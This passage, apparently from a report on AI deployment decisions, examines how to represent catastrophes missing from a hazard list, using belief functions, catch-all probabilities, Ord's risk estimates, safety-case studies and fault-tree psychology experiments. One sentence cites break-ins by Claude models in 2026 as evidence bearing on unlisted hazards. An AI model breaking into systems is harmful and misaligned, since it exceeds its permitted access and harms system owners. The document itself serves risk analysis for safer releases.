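With the open-world notation of Skau and colleagues, the analysts must choose among these treatments explicitly. To get betting probabilities, they can "close" the masses by combining them with a list they treat as complete. Suppose they close on the four outcomes. If the 0.02 supports "none of these four", Dempster's rule removes it and the payoff is +0.86. If it supports "absolutely anything", it moves to the whole frame and the payoff is −0.5. If they instead close on five outcomes, including "some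 other catastrophe", mass supporting "none of these four" moves to the fifth and the payoff is −1. Skau and colleagues warn that the pignistic probability "may not be a stable quantity" when the list is probably incomplete.

### Decision rules for belief functions

In *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, Strat (2013 online; 1989 conference paper) points out that when information is insufficient, "no theory can prescribe actions without making additional assumptions". For belief functions, the assumption is about how to treat mass assigned to a set of several outcomes. The table applies the main decision rules in Denœux's review to the same masses: 0.90 on N, 0.04 on specific catastrophes and 0.06 on the whole frame.

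| Rule | How it values mass on several outcomes | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower expectation | by the worst outcome | −2 | hold |
| upper expectation | by the best outcome | +4 | deploy |
| Hurwicz | weight α on the worst, 1 − α on the best | 4 − 6α | deploy if α < 2/3 |
| pignistic | by the plain average | −0.5 | hold |
| minimax regret | by the largest regret | regret of 9.2 for deploying, 7.7 for holding | hold |
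| Shafer's goals | neutral on any goal it leaves open | score of 94 for deploying, 92 for holding | deploy |
| dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | no single value | no preference | undecided |

Regret is how much less value an option yielded than the best option would have. Deploying before a catastrophe brings a regret of 92, and holding back before a quiet year brings 8. The choice under this rule depends on where the analysts put the reserve. If they move the 0.02 from the whole frame to the empty set, the regret of deploying drops to 7.36 and that of holding back to 7.52, so the board deploys.

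Shafer doubted that people have ready-made utilities for an analyst to measure, and in 1982 he proposed scoring options by the goals they achieve or defeat. Suppose the board gives a weight of 8 to gaining the benefit and 100 to avoiding a catastrophe. Deploying achieves the first goal. The belief that deploying achieves the second goal is 0.90 and the belief that it defeats that goal is 0.04, so the score is 8 + 90 − 4 = 94. Holding back achieves the second goal and defeats the first, so its score is 100 − 8 = 92. Shafer's paper remained unpublished until 2016, and few people have examined the method.

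The rules in the last row allow a board to have no preference. Under interval dominance, the board prefers an option only if its lower expectation is at least as high as the other's upper expectation. Under maximality, it prefers an option only if that option does at least as well under every probability distribution that fits the masses. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one of those distributions. Holding back always has a value of 0 here, and the range from −2 to +4 includes 0, so all three rules leave the choice undecided. The board must still act, and if it holds back whenever the analysis is undecided, it makes the same decisions as it would using the lower expectation.

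The Hurwicz rule expresses the board's attitude to ambiguity as a number, α. Denœux reports that Strat interpreted α as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. On that reading, the board should deploy if it puts the probability that the 0.06 belongs to a catastrophe below two thirds. Ma and colleagues proposed calculating α from the masses, so that more ambiguity produces more caution. In this example their formula gives an α of only 0.06, because 94% of the mass is on single outcomes, and the payoff of deploying is +3.64. The board would then be assuming that nearly all of the ambiguity resolves in its favour, even though the formula was meant to make it cautious.

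Pignistic probability has no parameter like α, but the payoff it gives depends on how the frame is divided. Merging B, C and S into a single outcome, "listed catastrophe", reduces the share of the 0.06 that counts as catastrophe from three quarters to half. The payoff rises from −0.5 to +1, and the board deploys. Denœux cites a proof by Wilson that, over all the ways of subdividing a frame, the pignistic payoff ranges from the lower expectation to the upper one. The choice of frame can therefore change the payoff as much as the choice of α can, and it is much harder for a board to notice.

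Smets described one of his last papers as proving that the pignistic transformation is "compulsory". Denœux thinks the argument needs a critical re-examination, and contrasts it with rival axioms by Jean-Yves Jaffray. Jaffray's extra axiom applies when one set's worst outcome is at least as good as another's worst, and its best is at least as good as the other's best. Mass on the first set must then be worth at least as much as mass on the second. This makes a set's value depend only on its worst and best outcomes, which rules out averaging and leaves a family of rules like Hurwicz's. That is attractive for hazard lists, because splitting one hazard into two would no longer make a release look more dangerous. But Jaffray's formula also assigns values only to non-empty sets, so it doesn't determine the value of a reserve on the empty set.

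### A reserve that is the same for every option

In the worked decision, holding the model back had a value of exactly 0, which assumes that an unlisted catastrophe can follow only from release. That assumption may be wrong, because other developers release models too, and some unlisted catastrophes could happen whatever this board decides.

Let d be the probability of an unlisted catastrophe if the developer deploys, and h the probability if it holds back. Suppose for simplicity that the listed catastrophes can follow only from deployment, and use a catch-all so that the reserve counts in full. Then

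payoff of deploying = 8 − 100 × (0.07 + d)

payoff of holding = −100h

and the difference is 1 − 100 × (d − h). The board should hold back only if deployment raises the probability of an unlisted catastrophe by more than 0.01. If d and h are both 0.02, the reserve cancels and the board deploys, just as it would with no reserve. The same happens if both are 0.3. If the model would help people to cope with unlisted hazards from elsewhere, h could exceed d, and the reserve would then be a reason to release it.

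In any formalism, a statement such as "we reserve 2% for hazards we have not thought of" doesn't help with a decision until somebody estimates how that probability differs between the options. This is hard to estimate for a hazard nobody can describe, but analysts do know some things about the options. A release limited to a few hundred customers, with no access to other computer systems, that the developer can reverse within hours leaves fewer ways for anything to go wrong than a permanent release to everyone.

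Suppose such a limited release brings 4 units of benefit, with a probability of 0.035 for the listed catastrophes and 0.002 for an unlisted one. Without the reserve, the expected net benefit is +1 for full release and +0.5 for limited release, so the board chooses full release. With the reserve, it is −1 for full release, +0.3 for limited release and 0 for holding back, so the board chooses limited release. The reserve changes the design of the release even though nobody has named the hazard. This result depends on the judgment that limiting the release cuts the unlisted risk by a factor of ten.

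### A reserve with no limit on the loss

The example also assumed that an unlisted catastrophe causes a loss of 100, but an unknown hazard might be far worse than anything on the list. If the loss is L, the payoff of deploying with a reserve of r is 1 − rL, which is negative when L is greater than 1/r. A reserve of 0.02 rules out the release if L is above 50, and a reserve of one in a million rules it out if L is above a million. If L has no upper limit, any reserve above zero rules out the release, however large the benefit.

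The same reasoning would rule out releasing a new spreadsheet program, since nobody can be certain that it won't lead to disaster by some unknown route. It would also rule out holding back if that option carries a small reserve. Every option then has an infinite expected loss, so comparing them is meaningless.

Expected loss can grow without limit even when worse outcomes are less likely. Suppose the analysts reserve 0.02 for a loss of 100, 0.002 for a loss of 1,000, 0.0002 for a loss of 10,000, and so on. Each step adds 2 units of expected loss. To keep the total finite, the probabilities have to fall faster than the losses grow, or the board has to set a maximum loss. The usual axioms for expected utility effectively require a limit on losses. Denœux explains that under the continuity axiom, mixing any prospect, however bad, with a good enough alternative can make it acceptable, and Jaffray's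 axioms for belief functions keep this condition. A board that regards some loss as infinitely bad therefore needs a different decision theory, and changing how it represents its beliefs is not enough.

### Tests on safety arguments

The most relevant evidence on whether any of this improves real decisions comes from safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that work on safety cases for frontier AI focuses on justifying deployment. They object that such a case treats a system as safe because the developer could not find problems, which is weak evidence about problems nobody thought to look for.

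Researchers in older industries have proposed many ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report (journal version 2017). Six belong to the Dempster–Shafer family, five use Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of dependent claims, and one takes a weighted average. For each technique, they tried to reproduce its inventors' own example, then changed the example to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine. For two of the others they had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example did not lend itself to variation.

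The effect of an explicit entry for incompleteness depends on how it feeds into the conclusion, and it can be small. One ordinary probabilistic technique, based on a Bayesian network, includes confidence that the hazard list is complete. Its inventors had set this at 85%. Raising it to 99.9% gave a confidence in safety of 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1%, which means being almost sure that the list has gaps, still gave 86.4%.

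Another counterexample shows the same dependence on the frame in a Dempster–Shafer technique that people had proposed for actual safety decisions. Graydon and Holloway applied the technique to an argument with 21 hazards. They cut support from 0.80 to 0.05 for the claim that engineers had eliminated one of the hazards. The calculated support for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because good evidence about the other hazards hid the failure. They then described nineteen of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. Support for the safety claim dropped to 0.079, and the verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable.

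Few of the techniques came with a clear procedure for turning the confidence figure into a decision, and only two had been tried on people. In an experiment on a Dempster–Shafer technique, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. Their judgments differed from the technique's results by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as from their own earlier judgments. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but this is evidence of the technique's appeal rather than its accuracy.

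Counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway say they have not shown the underlying theories to be wrong. They ask for evidence that different analysts get similar results from the same argument, that equivalent arguments get similar scores, and that low confidence goes with more accidents.

### Comparisons with Bayesian analysis

Engineers have compared belief functions with probability more directly, mostly on small artificial problems. Kim, Yoo and Choi (2014), in *Comparison among Methods of Modeling Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Estimation*, considered a part under a stress of 190 units. The part's strength has a standard deviation of 20 and a mean known only to lie between 200 and 250.

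| Method | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| probability, all means equally likely | average 0.079, 90th percentile 0.23 |
| interval analysis | between 0.001 and 0.309 |
| belief functions, 90th percentile | between 0.154 and 0.309 |

Kim and colleagues set the true mean at 225, which makes the true probability of failure about 0.04. As expected, all the cautious estimates are much too high in this case, because they are designed to guard against a bad mean. The methods could also lead to different decisions. An engineer who accepts any part with a 90th percentile below 0.25 would pass this one using probability but be undecided using belief functions. The study compares the estimates but not the total losses from acting on them.

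In *Evidence Theory Approach and Bayesian Approach for Modeling Uncertainty*, Soundappan and Nikolaidis recommend calculating both the lower and upper probabilities of evidence theory and Bayesian probabilities. A large gap between the lower and upper probabilities suggests collecting more information before deciding, and if that is not feasible, Bayesian probabilities can help. In the running example, the 0.08 threshold lies between the lower probability of 0.04 and the upper probability of 0.10, so the board should commission more work.

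Soundappan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2004) repeat the advice in *Comparison of evidence theory and Bayesian theory for uncertainty modeling*, and demonstrate a method for testing the two approaches by how effective they are in making decisions. That is also the right standard for a reserve, although their test problems use uncertain inputs to a known formula, with no outcome missing from the list.

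Studies of auditors show that the choice of formalism can affect what professionals report. In *Audit Risk Assessments Using Belief versus Probability*, Mock and Fukukawa asked for risk assessments either as beliefs or as probabilities, and also varied whether the statement under audit was worded positively or negatively. Their replication with American auditors, *Auditors' Risk Assessments* (Mock and Fukukawa, 2016), again found significant differences between beliefs and probabilities. Auditors also assessed the risk as higher when the wording was negative. However, *Auditors’ evidence evaluation and aggregation using beliefs and probabilities* (Fukukawa and Mock, 2012), an experiment with 48 experienced auditors, found no significant difference between the two formalisms in how strong the auditors judged the evidence to be on average. If the wording effect carries over to threat models,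 asking experts whether a list is complete could produce a smaller reserve than asking whether something is missing from it.

None of these studies measured the harm an open-world reserve prevents or the benefits lost by using one. Denœux concluded that very little was known about how well belief functions describe human decisions, and that comparing how well the rules help people decide would take considerably more work. An experiment on the reserve would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could remove some known hazards from a list, ask one group to decide with a reserve on the empty set, another with a catch-all and a third with neither, and score each group on the accidents it allowed and the benefits it gave up.

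## Toby Ord's risk table and an explicit entry for other catastrophes

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how likely various dangers are to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Unforeseen human-made risks get their own line in Ord's table, so the table has a catch-all with a number attached. The main entries are:

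| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| all natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| total | 1 in 6 |

Ord names the "other" risks but discusses them only briefly, so only the unforeseen line is a true catch-all. It makes up about a fifth of the total and is more than thirty times the entry for nuclear war.

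These are Ord's personal estimates, informed by the research for the book but not calculated from a model. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". Ord justifies a large entry for unforeseen risks by arguing that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in the book, and that the discovery of new risks has not slowed since. That is a good reason to reject an entry of zero, but not to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

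Unforeseen technologies have not yet caused a smaller disaster, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity. This is only weak evidence against a risk this high, because most of the danger would come from technologies that do not exist yet.

*The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) reviews developments in climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. These do not include the table's entry for unforeseen risks. It is hard to see what news, other than the discovery of a new risk, would raise or lower that estimate.

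### When the argument itself is wrong

A risk estimate can also be too low because the reasoning behind it is faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

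Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, so the reader's estimate is about a thousand times the report's.

Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. The argument put the chance of creating dangerous "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. It has about thirty steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that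 it contains an error.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety reasoning. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was under one in a trillion, lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) may be small.

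The correction matters most for very low estimates. If a report puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw barely changes the estimate and could as easily lower it as raise it. Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Likewise, a reserve that is the same for every option cancels out of the deployment decision.

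The formula applies directly to the running example. The analysts' probability of 0.07 for a listed catastrophe assumes that their analysis is sound and their list complete. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it has a serious gap, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe if it does:

0.07 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.083.

This is just above the threshold of 0.08, so the board holds the model back. The second term is 0.02, the same as the original reserve, but it is now the product of two judgments that people can dispute separately. The first is how likely the analysis is to have a serious gap, and the record of similar analyses gives some guidance on that. The second is the probability of a catastrophe if it does have one, about which Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea". The term also includes mistakes about the listed hazards, so it is broader than a catch-all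 for unlisted ones.

### How probable is the evidence if the truth is something else?

Analysts also have to update a catch-all's probability as evidence arrives, and this has troubled philosophers more than choosing the initial value. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed that scientists add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the theories they are comparing. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how probable that hypothesis made the evidence. The catch-all is hard to update this way because "some other theory" makes no specific prediction, such as where a planet should appear, that scientists can compare with the evidence.

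*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If those are the only two hypotheses and they start out equally probable, the inspector becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are surprising even for a careless kitchen, and the inspector begins to wonder whether the test strips are contaminated.

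Suppose the inspector had started with a catch-all of 0.02 and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. The result depends almost entirely on how probable the catch-all made five positives:

| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Catch-all afterwards | Careless kitchen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 32, as if each test were a coin toss | 80% | 20% |
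| 1 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The inspector has no basis for choosing a row before thinking of the contaminated strips. The missing figure also affects the listed hypotheses, because all the probabilities must sum to one.

The difficulty is smaller for a list of hazards, because "some other catastrophe" implies that a catastrophe will happen. If one occurs and nobody knows the cause, the analysts can calculate the 22% chance of an unlisted cause without guessing anything further. The difficulty remains for evidence gathered before a catastrophe. Nobody knows how probable the break-ins by Claude models in 2026 would have been if some unlisted hazard were developing, so the analysts can't calculate how much the break-ins should have raised the probability of a catch-all.

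Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that such gaps are normal in science. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. According to Stanford, the history of science is full of "unconceived alternatives", theories that fitted the available evidence equally well but that nobody had yet thought of. Ord and colleagues give an example, although they use it to illustrate the failure of a theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.

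A threat model that eliminates hazards one by one has the same weakness. Defenders of science reply to Stanford that research communities are now larger and more varied, so they overlook less. This reply is weaker for frontier AI because the technology that might create the hazards is new. Stanford's argument supports keeping a catch-all, but it doesn't determine how large the catch-all should be or how evidence should change it.

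### Leaving the number blank

Shimony's own solution was to assign no probability to the catch-all. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote of the "utter intractability" of that probability, thought scientists could do without it by comparing only the theories they have. The food inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is about three million times as probable as a careful one, because the catch-all's probability cancels out of that ratio.

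Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this into open-minded Bayesianism, which has two modes. In the "vocal" mode, the catch-all's probability is left as an unknown, τ. In the "silent" mode, all probabilities are conditional on the truth being on the current list. They recommend using the silent mode until a new hypothesis appears, switching to the vocal mode to make room for it, and then switching back. They accept the drawback that the method gives only conditional beliefs.

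That drawback may be acceptable for comparing theories, but a board deciding on a release needs an unconditional probability of catastrophe. In the vocal mode, this probability depends on τ, which could be anything between zero and one, so the board cannot decide. In the silent mode, it is about 0.0714, which equals the pignistic probability with the reserve on the empty set, and the board deploys. The silent mode and the pignistic calculation both allow for an incomplete list but then calculate as if it were complete.

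The method also has a theoretical drawback. If the true hypothesis is on the list, ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that beliefs will, in a certain sense, converge on the truth given enough evidence. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, and proposes a "forward-looking" version that keeps a form of it.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the premise that catch-alls are defective and argues that ordinary Bayesianism copes well with new ideas. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories is guessing whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. For de Canson, learning about short stories does not add a possibility to the world. The person becomes able to distinguish something that was previously part of an undivided remainder. On this view, discovering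 a hazard means drawing a new line inside "some other catastrophe".

### What happens when someone finds a new hazard

Suppose the analysts assign 0.02 to the catch-all and then realise that trading agents could set off a financial collapse. They can split the 0.02 into 0.008 for the collapse and 0.012 for whatever is still unlisted. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" a new theory from the catch-all. The other probabilities stay the same and the total for catastrophe is still 0.09, but engineers now have a specific hazard to work on. A safeguard that eliminated it would lower the total to 0.082, which still doesn't quite meet the board's requirement.

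Analysts cannot split mass on the empty set like this, because the empty set has no smaller subset to receive it and no later evidence can move it out. They have to build a new frame with five outcomes and reassign all the masses. They also have to decide whether the 0.04 on the old frame, which meant "one of these four", should now mean "one of these five".

They could try to do this mechanically by treating the old frame as the result of ruling out the financial collapse. To undo that step as cautiously as possible, they would find the least specific masses on the new frame that give back the old ones when they rule the collapse out again. The 0.02 on the empty set then moves to the collapse, but the 0.90 on "no catastrophe" moves to "no catastrophe or a financial collapse", and every other set also gains the collapse as a member. The pignistic probability of the collapse is then about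 0.50. Nobody would accept that, so the analysts have to use their judgment, with little guidance from the old masses.

Earman worried that shaving off leaves less and less probability for later theories. If each discovery takes 40% of the catch-all, ten discoveries shrink it from 0.02 to about 0.0001. That might be right if the set of hazards were fixed, but not for a technology that keeps creating new ones.

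The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a more general rule for such discoveries. Ordinary updating rules out possibilities and rescales the rest, while their rule adds possibilities and keeps the ratios between the old ones. If a cyberattack was 1.5 times as probable as biological misuse before the discovery, it still is afterwards. The rule does not determine how probable the new outcome is. Karni and Vierø defend this by pointing out that ordinary Bayesianism does not specify the starting probabilities either.

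People in this first model always believe their list is complete, however often they have been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) corrects this by adding a consequence called "none of the above". After a discovery, the probability people leave for the unknown can shrink, stay the same or grow. When explorers mapped a new region of the Earth, less remained to be found, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask.

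In the running example, the three reactions would look like this if the financial collapse gets a probability of 0.008 each time. When that probability does not come from the catch-all, it comes from the listed outcomes in proportion to their existing probabilities.

| | Financial collapse | Still unlisted | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the discovery | none | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| the unknown shrinks | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.090 |
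| the unknown stays the same | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| the unknown grows | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.107 |

The last row may be the most sensible if the analysts found the collapse by accident and now trust their search less. A discovery can then count against release even though it gives engineers something to fix.

Karni and Vierø also fill two gaps that the deployment decision exposed. First, they supply the missing payoff for the empty set by giving "none of the above" a utility. This utility is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting, and an observer could in principle infer it from that person's choices. Second, they let the chance of a surprise depend on the option. In their example, a patient choosing between an old medicine and a newly approved one would bet that the new one is more likely to work, but takes the old one because the new one is more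 likely to have unknown side effects. A board can use the same reasoning to prefer a limited release to a full one.

They argue that adding a catch-all to the standard models of expected utility would not achieve this. Those models assume that people can compare every imaginable option, including one that delivers the unknown consequence for certain, but nobody could describe or honour such an offer. The models also fix the possible states of the world in advance, so they cannot represent how a discovery changes beliefs about what remains unknown. A single extra row in a table can therefore give the board a probability today, but the analysts need a further rule for revising it.

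### When a discovery changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* uses an example to show why keeping the old ratios seems harmless. Someone wonders whether tonight's film will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. They might then realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which divides the existing possibilities more finely, or that the film could be a drama, which adds a possibility. Neither thought seems to be a reason to change the odds of French against German.

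Steele and Stefánsson nevertheless deny that the rule is a general requirement of rationality. In their view, becoming aware of something replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one, and can change how a person understands the propositions they had already considered. There is then no clear boundary between the beliefs the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

A threat model could easily run into this. Suppose the analysts consider a cyberattack more likely than biological misuse, partly because trading platforms keep failing and they take this as a sign that attackers are probing the platforms. Then they realise that trading agents reacting to one another could be causing the failures. The failures are now weaker evidence of attackers, so a cyberattack should become less probable relative to biological misuse. Taking 0.008 from the catch-all and leaving everything else alone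 would wrongly keep the ratio between the two unchanged.

Some defenders of the rule want to narrow it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's counterexamples by separating two stages. People first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to it, and a rule about ratios applies only to the second stage. The practical advice for analysts is much the same on either view. After finding a new hazard, they should check whether it explains any evidence they had been using for the old ones.

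### A number for something nobody can describe

A catch-all provides most of the benefits the open world seemed to offer. Suppose investigators of a catastrophe have ruled out every listed cause except sabotage, which started with a probability of 0.02. If the catch-all also started at 0.02, sabotage and an unlisted cause are now equally probable. If that 0.02 is instead assigned to the empty set, the pignistic probability of sabotage is 1, as it would be with a closed list.

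Analysts must still assign the catch-all a probability. De Canson quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley asking "on what basis are we to determine" the probability of something about which we know nothing. For a cyberattack, analysts can argue about past incidents, the model's abilities and the state of the defences. But one careful analyst could give "some other catastrophe" a probability of 0.001 and another 0.1, and no test of the model would show which was closer. In the running example, the board would release the model at 0.001 and hold it back at 0.1.

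Toby Ord's table puts engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks both at 1 in 30, so a reader who sees only the figures may trust them equally. But people can check the pandemic estimate against laboratory accidents and advances in biotechnology, and they have no similar evidence for unforeseen risks. Experiments also show that people judge "other" entries poorly, so asking more experts may not improve that estimate.

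Smets's model needs a value for m(∅) just as a catch-all needs a probability, so none of this favours the empty set. Guessing m(∅) does less visible harm mainly because it has so little effect on the decision. Incident counts may eventually narrow the range for some kinds of hazard, which would help equally with a catch-all and the empty set.

A range is easier to defend than a single figure and may be enough for the board to decide. If the analysts agree only that the catch-all lies between 0.015 and 0.05, the probability of a catastrophe is at least 0.085 and the board should withhold release. If the range starts at 0.005, it includes values that would favour release, and the board still has to settle whether the catch-all is that low.

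Ord and colleagues suggest a way to proceed without even a range. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they asked how low the unknown probability would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. In the running example, the catch-all would have to be below 0.01. The board can ask the people who want to release the model to argue for that figure.

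## The fault-tree experiment and how people judge what a list omits

Anyone who argues that a catch-all's probability is below 0.01 has to judge how much the list leaves out. The psychology paper *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested how well people do this by asking why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed causes from the list, people moved only a small part of those causes' share to "all other problems".

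### Why a car won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The complete tree in this experiment had six branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh entry covered all other problems. One group of college students saw the complete tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches missing. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many delays each entry caused. The instructions warned all groups that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The same team reprinted the instructions and results in a later chapter (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, in *Facts vs. Fears*).

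Students who saw the complete tree gave a combined 39.0% to the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 7.8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "other" about 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%.

| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| students, complete tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
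| students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| mechanics, complete tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave the rest of the missing share to the branches still listed. In the first shortened tree, their answers nearly matched what normalisation would produce. The four remaining entries had totalled 61.1% in the complete tree, and dividing each by 0.611 gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "other". The students gave 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. They answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist, although they had been told in the instructions that some were missing.

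In a second study, the same team replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A short list can therefore lower people's estimate of the total danger as well as the share they assign to "other".

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have received, while students with the same tree gave it less than a third. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

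The figures in the last column come from other participants' answers, not from garage records, so the experiment measures inconsistency rather than error. The 7.8% in the complete tree could also be too low. The omitted causes were ones that most drivers know about and could be reminded of, so the experiment doesn't measure how people judge hazards that no one has thought of.

### Why "other" comes out too small

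Fischhoff and colleagues attributed this to availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A branch labelled "ignition system" helps people remember the faults it covers much more than one labelled "all other problems" does. In another of the team's studies, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people.

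Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the availability explanation against two others. One was ambiguity: a person who sees no ignition branch might count a wiring fault as a battery problem. The other was credibility, since people might reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability had a broad effect, and ambiguity added to it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, so the shortfall cannot be justified as reasonable trust in the tree's designer.

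The number of listed categories may also affect people's judgments. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for all the listed categories, and suggests that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Answers tend towards 1/2 when people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, but towards 1/7 when they are asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday.

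In the complete fault tree, "other" and the three branches that the researchers later removed made up four of the seven lines. In the shortened tree, "other" was one of four. If the students had divided the probability equally among the lines, the combined figure would have fallen from 57% to 25%. That drop of 32 points is close to the 33-point drop in their actual answers. But the number of lines can't be the whole explanation, because the students with the complete tree clearly didn't divide the probability equally. They gave the battery 26% and mischief 5%.

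Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier studies of this bias and found support for it, though it depended more on context than they had expected. The sample was 603 Americans, according to Peer Community In, which reviewed the work.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

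P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. "Unpacking" a description into its parts generally increases its support.

Suppose a failure has four equally likely causes, and each cause has a support of 2 when the question names it and 1 when a general phrase covers it.

- A list names two causes and adds "other". The supports are 2, 2 and 1 + 1, so "other" gets one third, although it covers half the causes.
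- Four people each judge one cause against everything else. Each answers 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and the four answers sum to 1.6.
- Two people judge the same cause, one estimating the probability that it is responsible and the other that it is not. They answer 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found all of these patterns among doctors and medical students. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last 50% on average. The other half saw the same two diagnoses plus three more, and gave the additional three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The doctors' estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. This bias appeared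 even though the researchers had told every doctor that the answers should add up to 100%.

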